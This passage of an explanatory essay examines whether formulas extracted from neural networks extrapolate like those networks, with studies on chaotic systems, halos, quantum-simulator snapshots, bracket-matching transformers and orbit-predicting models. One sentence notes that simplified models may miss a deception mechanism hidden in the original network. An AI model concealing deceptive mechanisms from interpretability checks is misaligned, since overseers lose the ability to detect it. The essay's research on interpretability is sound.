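The reversal depends on a measure that is hard to interpret. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. In the Lorenz system with about these constants, they grow roughly 2.5-fold per unit of time, so a starting error of one millionth reaches 1 after about 15 units, or 1,500 of the steps above. From then on, even the exact equations would predict the wrong position. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, give this as one reason not to judge models of chaotic systems by mean squared error.

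Over long runs, a useless model can score better on this measure than a perfect one. Let v be the variance of one coordinate along the true trajectory. Once a perfect model has drifted away from the truth, the two positions behave like independent draws, and their mean squared difference is 2v. A model that moves to the average position and stops there has a mean squared error of v.

The win over 200 trajectories is therefore good evidence only to the extent that it comes from the early part of each run. It's also a weak test of extrapolation. As Göring and colleagues point out, the Lorenz system with its usual constants has a single attractor, a region that trajectories eventually enter no matter where they start. A random starting point may be out of range, but the trajectory soon enters the region that the training data covered.

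Göring and colleagues propose two other measures. The first compares how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The second checks whether both settle into the same kind of motion in the same place. A simpler way to measure the law-network error is to give the law and the network the same states and compare the rates of change they predict, so that errors don't build up over time.

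### Did the formula remove noise?

Cranmer and colleagues connect their result to how surprisingly well simple mathematics describes the universe. At least four other explanations are more ordinary.

One possible explanation is that a large network fits chance patterns in its training data, while a formula with seven constants mostly can't. The published halo errors can't be used to test this, because 0.0634 is the network's error on the halos it was trained on. If its error on new halos with δ below 1 were 0.10, much of the rise from 0.0634 to 0.142 would be due to overfitting rather than density.

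Distillation can filter out some noise. In *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated people practising skills according to known laws, trained a network on the noisy scores, and extracted formulas from it. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the method recovered the laws when the noise was 0.01 or less. At 0.1 it failed to recover some of the power and exponential laws, and at 1 it found the right variables but struggled with the form of the laws.

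A good control experiment would use the same design to train networks on the same inputs with different amounts of noise, including none, and measure the law's advantage outside the training range each time. If noise explains the advantage, it should disappear for networks trained without noise.

The Lorenz result is unlikely to be due to the network fitting noise. Tan and colleagues added no noise to the trajectory, and the network's error was nearly the same on the training half (8.22) as on the test half (8.18).

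### Did the operators already suit the subject?

For the Lorenz system, Tan and colleagues allowed PySR only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are the only operations the true equations need. A list of permitted operators restricts the search much as a library of functions would, and this one ruled out nearly every wrong kind of equation. Tan and colleagues nevertheless present not having to supply such a library in advance as an advantage of their method.

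Göring and colleagues show how much such a choice can matter. They study SINDy, which builds equations by selecting from a list of candidate terms, on systems that can settle into several kinds of motion. They prove that if the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory is enough to identify the whole system, unless that trajectory satisfies a certain kind of algebraic equation. They also prove that among models flexible enough to fit anything, infinitely many match the observed region perfectly but go wrong elsewhere.

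They also tried SINDy with a term missing from its list of candidate terms. The Duffing oscillator, which can come to rest in either of two positions, has a cubic term in its equations. With that term on the list, SINDy recovered the motion around both positions from data collected around one, but without it, the equation was correct only near the data.

The same control can be applied to an extracted law by repeating the search without an operator that the true equations need, while allowing formulas just as long. For the Lorenz system, that could mean replacing multiplication with sine. If the new law still beats the network on the same test, its shortness explains the advantage. If it loses, the original law's advantage probably came from its operators.

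The choice of variables could matter as much as the operators. The halo formula uses only masses and distances, while the network also receives velocities, which could make it extrapolate worse. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) found that differences of this sort can account for most of an apparent advantage. It re-examined four papers in which short programs had handled new situations better than neural networks.

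In one case, programs steered a simulated racing car around unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed, but the networks also drove faster. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with a smaller reward for speed. Of those that learned to complete their training track, between 69 and 100 per cent also completed each new one. In another case, networks that saw an entire grid scored almost nothing when the grid grew to 100 by 100. Simpler networks given only the programs' limited observations and their own previous action scored perfectly on four of the five tasks.

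The equivalent control for the halos is a network trained on masses and distances alone. If its error on the dense halos falls to about 0.09, the formula's advantage came from ignoring the velocities.

### How much did refitting the constants help?

The halo formula's constants were refit to the true values, not to the network's outputs. The refit used only the training halos, so it can't have leaked information about the dense halos or given the formula any data that the network lacked.

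It did turn the experiment into a comparison between a formula with seven constants and a large network, both fitted to the same halos.

Cranmer and colleagues don't give the formula's error before the refit, so the share of the gain that the refit explains is unknown. Testing three versions on the held-out halos would reveal it:

1. the formula with the constants that symbolic regression found
2. the formula with its constants refitted to the network's outputs on the training halos
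3. the formula with its constants refitted to the true values for those halos

If the second version does about as well as the third, refitting to real-world data explains very little of the gain. If only the third beats the network, the gain came from that data and not from anything extracted from the network.

A law can beat its network without a refit. Tan and colleagues never refitted the constants in their Lorenz formulas. They held the formulas fixed and retrained the part that compresses ten numbers to three, which reduced the test error from 15.65 to 12.66, but the network still had a lower error on that test.

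### Do researchers publish only the favourable cases?

Researchers have less reason to publish a formula that extrapolates worse than the network it came from. A neighbouring field, which uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, shows evidence of this kind of reporting bias. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles claiming that machine learning outperformed a standard numerical method, and found that 60 of them had used a weak baseline for the comparison. They also found signs that negative results often go unreported.

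The studies discussed here include no comparable review. Cranmer and colleagues deserve credit for listing the force laws their method failed to recover, but they compared the extrapolation of a law with that of its network on only one dataset, with one cut-off.

The usual demonstrations also favour formulas, because the truth is a short formula and a search that finds it exactly will be correct outside the training range too. *A Neural-Guided Dynamic Symbolic Network for Exploring Mathematical Expressions from Data* (2023) compares a formula search with an MLP on 2 sin(1.3x) cos(x), with training inputs between −2 and 2 and test inputs between −5 and 5. Kahlmeyer and colleagues use Newton's law of cooling, where a polynomial fits the first 35 minutes and then predicts that the object will become colder than the room.

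To measure the bias, someone would have to choose the problems in advance, include some with no short true formula, extract one law from each network, and publish every result. Morales and Sheppard already extract formulas from trained networks on a fixed list of problems, and *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* draws its 150 test equations at random, so no one can pick the easy ones. But both use problems whose answers are formulas.

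The choice of operators looks like the most likely of the four explanations for the Lorenz result, since that experiment had neither noise nor refitted constants. The evidence on the halos doesn't distinguish between the four.

### Good news or a warning

Suppose a halo has a true δ of 1.5, the law gives 1.45 and the network gives 1.2. An astronomer looking for a law of nature should be pleased. The network's mistakes on dense halos don't matter, because it has already helped to find the formula and is no longer needed.

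The law is much less useful to someone who has to predict the network's output, perhaps because other software depends on it. The law predicts 1.45, but the software will receive 1.2. Because the law is right about the world, checking it against physics won't reveal the network's mistake, and a reader who relies on that check could wrongly conclude that the network is safe to use on dense halos.

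Having both the law and the network can still be useful. By the triangle inequality, the network's error on an input is at least the gap between their outputs minus the law's own error. If experience with dense halos suggests that the law is accurate to within 0.09, and the two outputs differ by 0.25, the network must be off by at least 0.16. This check can reveal a network error without a true value for that halo, but establishing the law's accuracy requires true values for similar halos.

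## Laws that extrapolate worse than their networks

The dark-matter formula had a lower error than its network on unusually dense halos. A formula can also extrapolate worse than its network, matching it closely on ordinary data but diverging from it on new inputs.

### Formulas for a network that reads atoms

In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) trained networks on snapshots from a quantum simulator, a grid of atoms that physicists control with lasers to imitate a magnet. Each snapshot records 64 atoms as +1 or −1. They trained one network to tell whether a snapshot came from before or after a change in the grid's behaviour, and another to estimate Ω, the strength of the laser field that drives the atoms between their two states.

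Both networks contain several branches. Each branch processes one small pattern of atoms, such as a single atom or a pair of neighbours, and averages its results over the whole grid. A penalty during training pushes the outputs of unneeded branches towards zero, and an MLP computes the network's final output from the rest. The researchers ran PySR on this MLP, with the branch outputs as variables. They allowed only addition, multiplication by constants, and powers up to the fourth.

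They then built three families of snapshots by hand. The atoms are disordered in the paramagnetic family, aligned in the ferromagnetic one, and arranged in a checkerboard in the antiferromagnetic one. Each snapshot is its family's fixed starting arrangement with four randomly chosen atoms flipped. No experiment produced these snapshots, so they have no true Ω, and the test measures only the law-network error.

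The table gives the R² between each formula for Ω and the network. The numbers in brackets are rank correlations, which are 1 if the formula puts the snapshots in the same order as the network and −1 if it exactly reverses the order. The variable z is the output of a branch that takes pairs of atoms as input.

| Snapshots | 11.5z + 0.386 | 13.8z − 1,110z³ + 0.407 | A similar cubic with two more terms |
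|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Paramagnetic | −5.9 (−0.31) | −7.1 (−0.31) | −6.3 (−0.25) |
| Ferromagnetic | −4.8 (−0.90) | −0.04 (0.90) | 0.38 (0.87) |
| Antiferromagnetic | −0.62 (0.72) | −0.26 (0.72) | 0.12 (0.76) |

On the paramagnetic snapshots, all three formulas do worse than always guessing the average, and the straight line almost completely reverses the ferromagnetic order.

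The cubic term probably causes the reversal. The straight line and the shorter cubic have rank correlations of the same size in every family, which suggests that both depend on the same z. The line always rises with z, while the cubic rises only until z = 0.064 and then falls. If the ferromagnetic snapshots lie beyond that point, the two formulas rank them in opposite orders.

The paramagnetic scores are weaker evidence of poor extrapolation than they look. R² compares the squared error with the variance of the network's outputs, and these outputs may vary little among snapshots that differ by only a few atoms. If a formula has an R² of 0.92 on real snapshots, and the outputs within a family have a tenth of the standard deviation, the same mean squared error would give an R² of 1 − 0.08/0.01 = −7. The formulas' errors may therefore be no larger on the paramagnetic snapshots than on real ones.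 Cybiński and colleagues note that the predictions mostly stay within the range of values found in the real data, but they don't give the errors in units of Ω. A narrow range of outputs could also explain a rank correlation of −0.31, but is unlikely to explain one of −0.90.

### Fitting only the boundary

The network that classifies snapshots is simpler because only the branch that reads single atoms stays active. Its answer therefore depends only on the magnetisation, the average of the 64 values. The MLP turns this average into a score whose sign determines the class.

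PySR found four formulas for the score, with R² values of 0.50, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00 on real snapshots. On the ferromagnetic family, their R² values were 0.84, 0.85, 0.56 and 0.76, so the formula with by far the worst fit in range was almost the best. On the other two families, all four had R² values of at least 0.96.

The researchers also fitted the boundary between the two classes, ignoring the score. The network switches class at a magnetisation of 0.387, and this threshold matched the network's class for every snapshot in all three families.

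The boundary is easier to extrapolate than the score because it lies inside the fitting range. Real snapshots fall on both sides of it, so the data show where it is. A formula for the score must also be right far from the boundary, where there may be no data. If the network's score is 8 and the formula gives 5, the formula is off by 3 but the class is still correct. The boundary rule fails only if it misplaces the boundary or the network switches class again elsewhere.

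The test behind the perfect result wasn't severe. If the ferromagnetic family starts from perfectly aligned atoms, four flips leave a magnetisation of at least 0.875 in size. Four flips to a perfect checkerboard give at most 0.125, so any threshold between these values would classify both families equally well. The comparison with PySR's formulas is also uneven, because the researchers judged those by their R² scores. A formula with an R² of 0.56 may still get every class right, and comparing the signs would show whether it does.

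Even so, it makes sense to fit the simplest law that answers the question. The threshold was enough to show that this network detects the atoms losing their initial alignment, not the checkerboard order that appears later. However, the threshold is a less informative law because it doesn't predict the score. A quantity such as Ω also has no boundary to fit instead.

### Simplified models of bracket matching

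In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in transformers. Researchers use their kind of simplified model, like an extracted law, to describe what a network computes, though it isn't a short formula.

The networks were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Their task was to predict the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions back. They were almost perfect on new bracket structures but only about 75 per cent accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

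The first layer appears to compute the depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to find the last unmatched opening bracket. The second layer does this through attention, which controls how much each position draws on earlier ones. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers, and it draws most on the position whose key best matches its query.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

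- **Projection** keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
- **Clustering** replaces each query or key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention** puts all the attention on the best-matching position.

They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needs no data.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures but differed considerably on new ones. Clustering had the same problem. With eight directions, the simplified model failed at some positions of depth 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. Someone who relied on either method would underestimate how well the network generalises.

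Much of the variation in the queries and keys depends on whether the depth is odd or even. Projection keeps this information but loses finer differences between depths, so the simplified model often attends to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. Deeper brackets may also use directions that hardly vary in shallow strings, and projection would drop these.

Only the deeper strings are clearly out of range, so some of this failure isn't really about extrapolation. Brackets can be nested in so many ways that almost every fresh string from the training distribution has a new structure. Friedman and colleagues report nearly identical results on these fresh strings and on long strings with new structures, so an ordinary random held-out split would have revealed the problem. The familiar structures on which the simplified models looked good were all in strings of at most 30 brackets,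 much shorter than typical training strings.

One-hot attention matched the original on every test except the one with deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over others, and one-hot attention removes this mistake. Because it corrects the network's mistakes, it describes the network less faithfully. For someone deciding whether to trust the network, a description that overstates its accuracy is more dangerous than one that understates it, because it hides failures.

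Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about AI safety. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified model, the original may still contain one.

The size of the gap depends on the task. In networks trained to complete Java code, simplified attention was less faithful on other programming languages but not on more deeply nested Java. The largest gap came from a component that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. After simplification, the network's predictions for repeated words stayed the same 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent of the time in other languages. There was no noticeable gap in a test where networks had to use a familiar verb in new combinations.

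### Later work on transformers

A rule can fit a network perfectly in range even if the network follows a different one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on such strings. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are badly nested, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few judged by the first bracket.

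The networks' attention on ordinary strings helped predict which rule they would follow. Networks with a component that tracked nesting violations usually followed the nesting rule. But a quarter of the most common type of these components reversed their attention pattern on the new strings. When the researchers replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, the effects on accuracy in and out of range were only weakly correlated (0.24). Networks with the most common type of component even followed the nesting rule more often after this change. A law about one component can therefore fail even when its author has correctly guessed the whole network's rule.

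*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports more encouraging results from five language-model tasks. Internal features that helped cause the model's answers on in-range inputs predicted which answers would be correct on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did. This is compatible with the bracket results because predicting whether an answer is correct is easier than describing how each component behaves.

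Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted short programs from small transformers trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens. They counted a program as successful if it matched the network's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs up to 150 tokens long. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the network could handle longer inputs, and on 9 of 14 formal languages, which include nested brackets. They failed on all six tasks and languages where the network couldn't handle longer inputs.

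These results show that some networks compute something on long inputs that a short program can describe. They don't show that the programs extrapolate, because Huang and colleagues also used inputs up to length 150 to extract them. Those lengths were out of range only for the networks. Testing a program's extrapolation would require extracting it from shorter inputs or testing it on longer ones.

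### Why a law stops following its network

The simplest cause is a term too small to notice in the fitting range. Suppose part of a network computes 2x + 0.001x⁵. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the second term never exceeds 0.001, so a search that favours short formulas will return 2x. At x = 10, that part of the network gives 120 and the law gives 20. More data from the same range will hardly help, but a single input at x = 4, where the gap is 1.02, would reveal the missing term.

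A law can also lack a variable, because researchers choose the variables using in-range data. Projection caused this kind of problem for the bracket networks. A tester can check for it by going outside the range, holding the law's variables fixed and changing one that it omits. In the Ω network, training suppressed the branch that reads single atoms, so the formulas leave it out. That omission is probably harmless, because the branch's output is a linear function of the magnetisation, and the real snapshots already run from almost full alignment to a thorough mixture. If the output is close to zero throughout that range, it can't become large elsewhere.

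An overly flexible formula has the opposite problem. Its extra terms and constants improve the fit in range, but the data barely constrain what they do outside it. Two of the formulas for the classifier's score show how little it takes:

| Formula for the score | R², real snapshots | R², ferromagnetic |
|---|---|---|
| −z² + 6.35z − 1.22 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| −1.55z² + 5.69z − 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The only structural difference is an adjustable constant in front of z². High powers are risky for this reason, and so is division, since a denominator may reach zero just outside the range. A tester can detect the problem by repeating the search on different halves of the data. If the resulting formulas agree inside the range but differ widely outside it, the data don't determine the law there.

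Finally, researchers may have fitted the law to the wrong output, such as the network's score when they only needed its class. Comparing the law with the network on both scores and classes will show whether their disagreement matters.

A law can also fail when the search works correctly, because the network can behave differently outside its training range. For example, a ReLU network's curve can become a straight line there.

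### Remedy: label more inputs with the network

A network can compute an output for any input, so an obvious remedy is to use it to generate data where real data are sparse. Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* They made new inputs by adding small random changes to the 10% of training points in the sparsest regions, and used a trained model, the teacher, to compute the outputs. They then added about one synthetic point for every nine real ones and ran PySR on the combined data.

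The table shows how much this reduced the formula's root-mean-square error when the teacher was a neural network and PySR selected the formula by its usual score. A negative number means the error increased.

| Dataset | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| AF2 | 61.1% | 49.7% |
| Pollen | 9.0% | 44.4% |
| AF1 | 39.3% | 38.8% |
| Gurson | −24.2% | 2.4% |
| White wine | −5.5% | −17.4% |
| Red wine | 7.0% | −30.6% |

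The researchers also tried other kinds of teacher, and trained other models on the extra data in place of formulas. Out-of-range error was lower in 52 of the 96 combinations, barely more than half. Among the combinations that used a formula, it was lower in about two-thirds.

Ramlan and colleagues suggest using held-out data from inside the range to decide whether to keep the formula trained with extra points, because good performance in range almost always predicts good performance outside it. This test would lead to the wrong choice for two of the six datasets in the table. On red wine, the extra points would look helpful in range, but they increased the out-of-range error by nearly a third. On Gurson, they would look harmful in range, although they helped slightly outside it.

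All these errors are measured against real data, so they don't show how well the formulas match the network. If the network extrapolates badly on red wine, a formula trained on its outputs may reproduce its errors. The formula would then be a poor law about wine, but it might still describe the network well.

The remedy should therefore work better for a law about a network than these results suggest, because the network's labels are correct by definition. But the added points must lie far enough outside the original range. In the example of 2x + 0.001x⁵, the gap at a new point x = 1.3 would be only 0.004. The new points also extend the fitting range, so any test of extrapolation has to go beyond them. Adding points also can't supply a variable that the researchers left out.

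### Remedy: train a smoother network

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, change the network before extracting a formula. They argue that ordinary networks learn functions too irregular for a short formula to follow, so they add a penalty during training:

loss = prediction error + λ · (average squared slope)

The slope is how quickly the output changes as the inputs change, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Jacobian regularisation, the version used here, measures slopes only at the training points. Lipschitz regularisation instead penalises large weights in a way that limits the slope everywhere.

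A comparison of formulas from smoothed and ordinary networks covered 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each. The Jacobian penalty raised the formulas' average R² by 0.053 and the Lipschitz penalty by 0.036. Both penalties helped on every dataset, but the gains were uneven. With the Jacobian penalty, three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain was only 0.028.

The smoothed networks can be much less accurate. On California house prices, a Jacobian penalty with λ = 0.3 reduced the network's own R² from 0.771 to 0.559. A formula may then be easier to extract partly because the network has learned less.

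Dhar and colleagues report no out-of-range tests, so their results don't show that smoothing helps a law extrapolate. The Jacobian penalty did better in range, but it doesn't directly constrain the network away from the training points. The Lipschitz penalty does, which might make it the better choice for extrapolation. (The published slope limits need checking before anyone relies on them. For the ordinary network on California house prices, the average slope is 34.9 and the estimated upper limit is 12.5, which can't both be right if they are in the same units.)

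Smoothing also produces a different network. That doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants a formula for house prices, but someone who has to explain a network already in use can't retrain it first, because the formula would then describe the retrained network instead.

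## Inputs on which rival laws disagree

A search for formulas usually returns several that fit about equally well. If two formulas differ by less than the tolerance everywhere in the fitting range, more data from that range won't help the tester choose between them. The tester needs an input for which the two formulas predict clearly different outputs.

Suppose part of a network takes one number x, the fitting range runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and the search returns two laws, 1/(1 + x²) and e^(−x²). Both are close to 1 − x² for small x, and they differ by less than 0.01 across the fitting range. If the network computes one of them exactly, the other also passes a test on that range with a tolerance of 0.01.

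| x | 1/(1 + x²) | e^(−x²) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.862 | 0.852 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 0.132 |
| 1.59 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The gap is largest at about x = 1.59. Farther out, both formulas approach zero, and at x = 10 they are as hard to tell apart as at x = 0.4.

The general rule is to choose, among the inputs that both laws cover, the x that maximises

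|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| / s(x)

where g₁ and g₂ are the two laws and s(x) is the size of the noise at x. The tester then runs the network on that input. Finding it takes only the formulas, so a computer can compare them at a million inputs before the network runs once.

For a law about the world, s(x) is the measurement error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.02x, the best input in the example moves to x = 1.25, where the gap is 7.2 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 at x = 1.59. A network with fixed weights has almost no noise, so the tolerance replaces s(x). If the gap is more than twice the tolerance, at most one of the laws can pass. Both would fail if the output at x = 1.59 were 0.15, and the tester would then need a new candidate.

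One input is enough to separate rival laws only if their constants are fixed before the test. Someone who claims only the shape e^(−cx²) can set c = 0.5 afterward, and the curve then passes almost exactly through 0.283 at x = 1.59. Testing two inputs prevents this adjustment. If the network computes 1/(1 + x²), the curve comes within 0.1 of its output at x = 0.8 only if c is above 0.535, and at x = 2.5 only if c is below 0.524, so no value of c works for both.

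### Where the rule comes from

Statisticians developed this rule for laboratory experiments, where each measurement costs money. In 1965, Hunter and Reiner proposed fitting both models to the existing data and then running the experiment on which the fitted models differ most. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) describes a later Bayesian method, proposed by Box and Hill, that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If two models predict normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is gap²/(2σ²), where the gap is the difference between their means, so maximising the divergence is the same as maximising the gap relative to the noise.

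In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with the problem of adjustable constants. Their T-criterion, as *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) explains it, fixes one model and chooses the set of inputs that maximises its smallest possible deviation from the other. In symbols, it picks inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ to maximise

min over θ of Σ wᵢ (g₂(xᵢ) − g₁(xᵢ, θ))²

where θ stands for the rival's constants. The rival may refit as well as it can, and the inputs should still expose it. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) gives the statistical reason for the criterion, which is that it maximises the power of the likelihood ratio test when the two models are close.

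The inputs that best distinguish rival laws are very hard to compute except for simple models. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) presents what it calls the first explicit solution since 1975, for polynomials whose degrees differ by two. Someone testing an extracted law avoids most of this difficulty, because the law's constants already have values.

Vision researchers use the same idea to compare neural networks as models of human sight. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) synthesised "controversial stimuli", images that two networks confidently classified as different digits, and asked people what they saw. Networks that did about equally well on ordinary digits differed clearly in how well they predicted people's answers. The networks in that study correspond to the rival laws, and the people correspond to the network from which the laws are extracted.

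### Five laws of gravity from one network

Vafa and colleagues extracted five force laws from their orbit-predicting transformer, a real example of too many rivals. Below are the laws, up to a constant factor, and what each predicts if the masses stay the same and the distance r doubles from 1 to 2.

| Sample | Formula for the force | Effect of doubling r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | rises |
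| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | none |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | none |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | depends on m₁ |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | none |
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² | falls to a quarter |

The five "galaxies" are random draws of 1,000 predictions each from one pool, all made by the same fine-tuned network. A network with fixed weights computes one function, so a formula that described it well on the first draw should also describe it on the other four. Getting five unrelated formulas is therefore good evidence that the search didn't find that function, and little reason to think the network uses five laws.

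The formulas from samples 2, 3 and 5 always give values between 0.54 and 1, so the largest force they allow is 1.85 times the smallest. But Vafa and colleagues sampled orbits from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units in size, and distance alone changes the true force by a factor of 19,600 between circular orbits of those two sizes.

Refitting on fresh samples is a cheap test that anyone with the network can run. Draw new inputs, label them with the network's outputs, repeat the search with the same settings, and compare the formulas. If their shapes differ, the data haven't determined a law. Two additions make the result easier to interpret:

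- Repeat the search on the same sample with a different random seed. If the formulas vary just as much, the variation comes from the search and not from the sample.
- Score each formula on the samples that didn't produce it. If all of them do badly, none describes the network. If all do well, they are rivals that need a discriminating input.

The search can find a short law when the predictions follow one. It recovered Newton's law from Vafa and colleagues' comparison model, which averaged the two known cases with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities.

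Passing the refitting test proves less than failing it, because the fresh samples come from the same range as the original ones. Near r = 1, for example, log(r) and 1 − 1/r are almost equal, so a search that returns the wrong one may do so on every refit.

The five laws disagree along a single elongated orbit, where the distance changes but the masses don't. With an eccentricity of 0.5, the planet's farthest distance is three times its nearest, so Newton's force changes ninefold, while the laws from samples 2, 3 and 5 predict a constant force. Plotting the network's predicted force along one such orbit would show whether it depends on distance.

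### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure differently. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate embedding for each, so the embeddings did not indicate which bins were neighbours at the start of training. In the released network, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its embedding had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that encodes position this imprecisely would have difficulty computing distances, and no formula in r could describe its force predictions well.

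They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the past positions to make long forecasts stable, and varied the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. To find out what the networks represent, they used linear probes, which try to read a quantity off the activations as a weighted sum. The approximate R² values were:

| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
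|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network given a short context becomes Newtonian, meaning it computes forces, while one given a long context becomes Keplerian, meaning it fits an ellipse to past positions and predicts later positions along it. The long-context networks made more accurate forecasts.

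We can't distinguish these two accounts by how accurate their forecasts are. Newton's law implies that bound orbits are ellipses, so both accounts predict the same next position on every clean orbit.

The probes do count as evidence, but a high score for the force is less telling than it looks. When the planet moves only a little between observations,

next position − 2 × current position + previous position ≈ (time step)² × acceleration

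so if a network's activations contain those three positions in linear form, a probe can read off the force whether or not the network ever uses it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on linear probes and that a probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, give another reason for caution. In their experiments with orbits and pendulums, making a physical quantity easier to read out of a model didn't automatically make its long forecasts more reliable.

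A stronger test would use a history on which the rules disagree. For example, a planet could circle its star at distance 1 and speed 1 for 80 observations, then have its speed raised to 1.2 before another 20. A rule that computes forces from the latest positions follows the new orbit, which reaches a distance of 2.57. A rule that fits one ellipse to all 100 points can't follow it, because no single ellipse passes through them all. The change has to last for many observations, since a network trained on noisy histories may treat one odd point as noise.

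This test works for the long-context network but not for the one that uses two positions. The star's mass is always the same in these simulations, so two positions a known time apart are normally enough to determine the whole ellipse, and an ellipse rule could also predict the next position from them. The two accounts then predict the same outputs from the same inputs and differ only over the steps in between. The same difficulty arises with rival accounts of networks trained on group operations. The tester therefore has to change something inside the network. If the network computes forces, altering the activations that encode the force should move the next position by the amount Newton's law predicts, and altering those that encode the ellipse should have no effect of its own.

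### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Researchers have argued for years over another set of rival laws, which describe how a transformer learns from examples in its prompt. In this task, the prompt contains 40 examples, each a list x of 20 numbers and a weighted sum y of them, followed by a new list whose y the transformer must predict. The weights are hidden but stay the same throughout the prompt. A trained transformer answers accurately without changing its parameters, so it must somehow estimate the weights as it reads.

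The early favourite was gradient descent, because von Oswald and colleagues had shown in 2022 that one layer of simplified attention can carry out one step of it. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a method of Newton's type instead. Let X be the table of examples and S = XᵀX. The two methods repeat these updates:

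- gradient descent: w → w − η(Sw − Xᵀy)
- Newton-type: M → 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy

Here w is the current estimate of the hidden weights, η is a step size, and M is an estimate of the inverse of S. The two methods can be distinguished by their speeds but not by a transformer's final answers, because both end at the same least-squares answer. In a direction where S has eigenvalue λ (roughly, how much the examples vary in that direction), gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ at each step, while the Newton-type method squares that error.

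The difference in speed depends on the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the worst error to a thousandth of its original size. Gradient descent and the heavy-ball method, a version of gradient descent that keeps some momentum from earlier steps, use their best constant settings. The Newton-type method starts from S divided by the square of its largest eigenvalue.

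| Condition number | Gradient descent | Heavy-ball (approx.) | Newton-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 346 | 35 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 346 | 30 |

Distinguishing heavy-ball from Newton-type methods requires ill-conditioned data, meaning data with a high condition number. The methods are almost indistinguishable at a condition number of 10 and differ clearly only when it is much higher.

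Fu and colleagues used a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type. They read a prediction from every layer by retraining only the final readout, then looked for the number of steps of each method that matched it best. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three Newton-type steps. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth. They repeated the experiment on data drawn from a distribution with a condition number of 100, rotated at random for each prompt so that the network couldn't learn one fixed correction. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, and the transformer still matched 21 Newton-type steps. (The count is higher than in the table partly because 40 random examples are usually worse conditioned than the distribution they come from.)

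This was strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that takes curvature into account. BFGS, another second-order method, matched the layers in the same way. They also point to later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can imitate the Newton-type updates.

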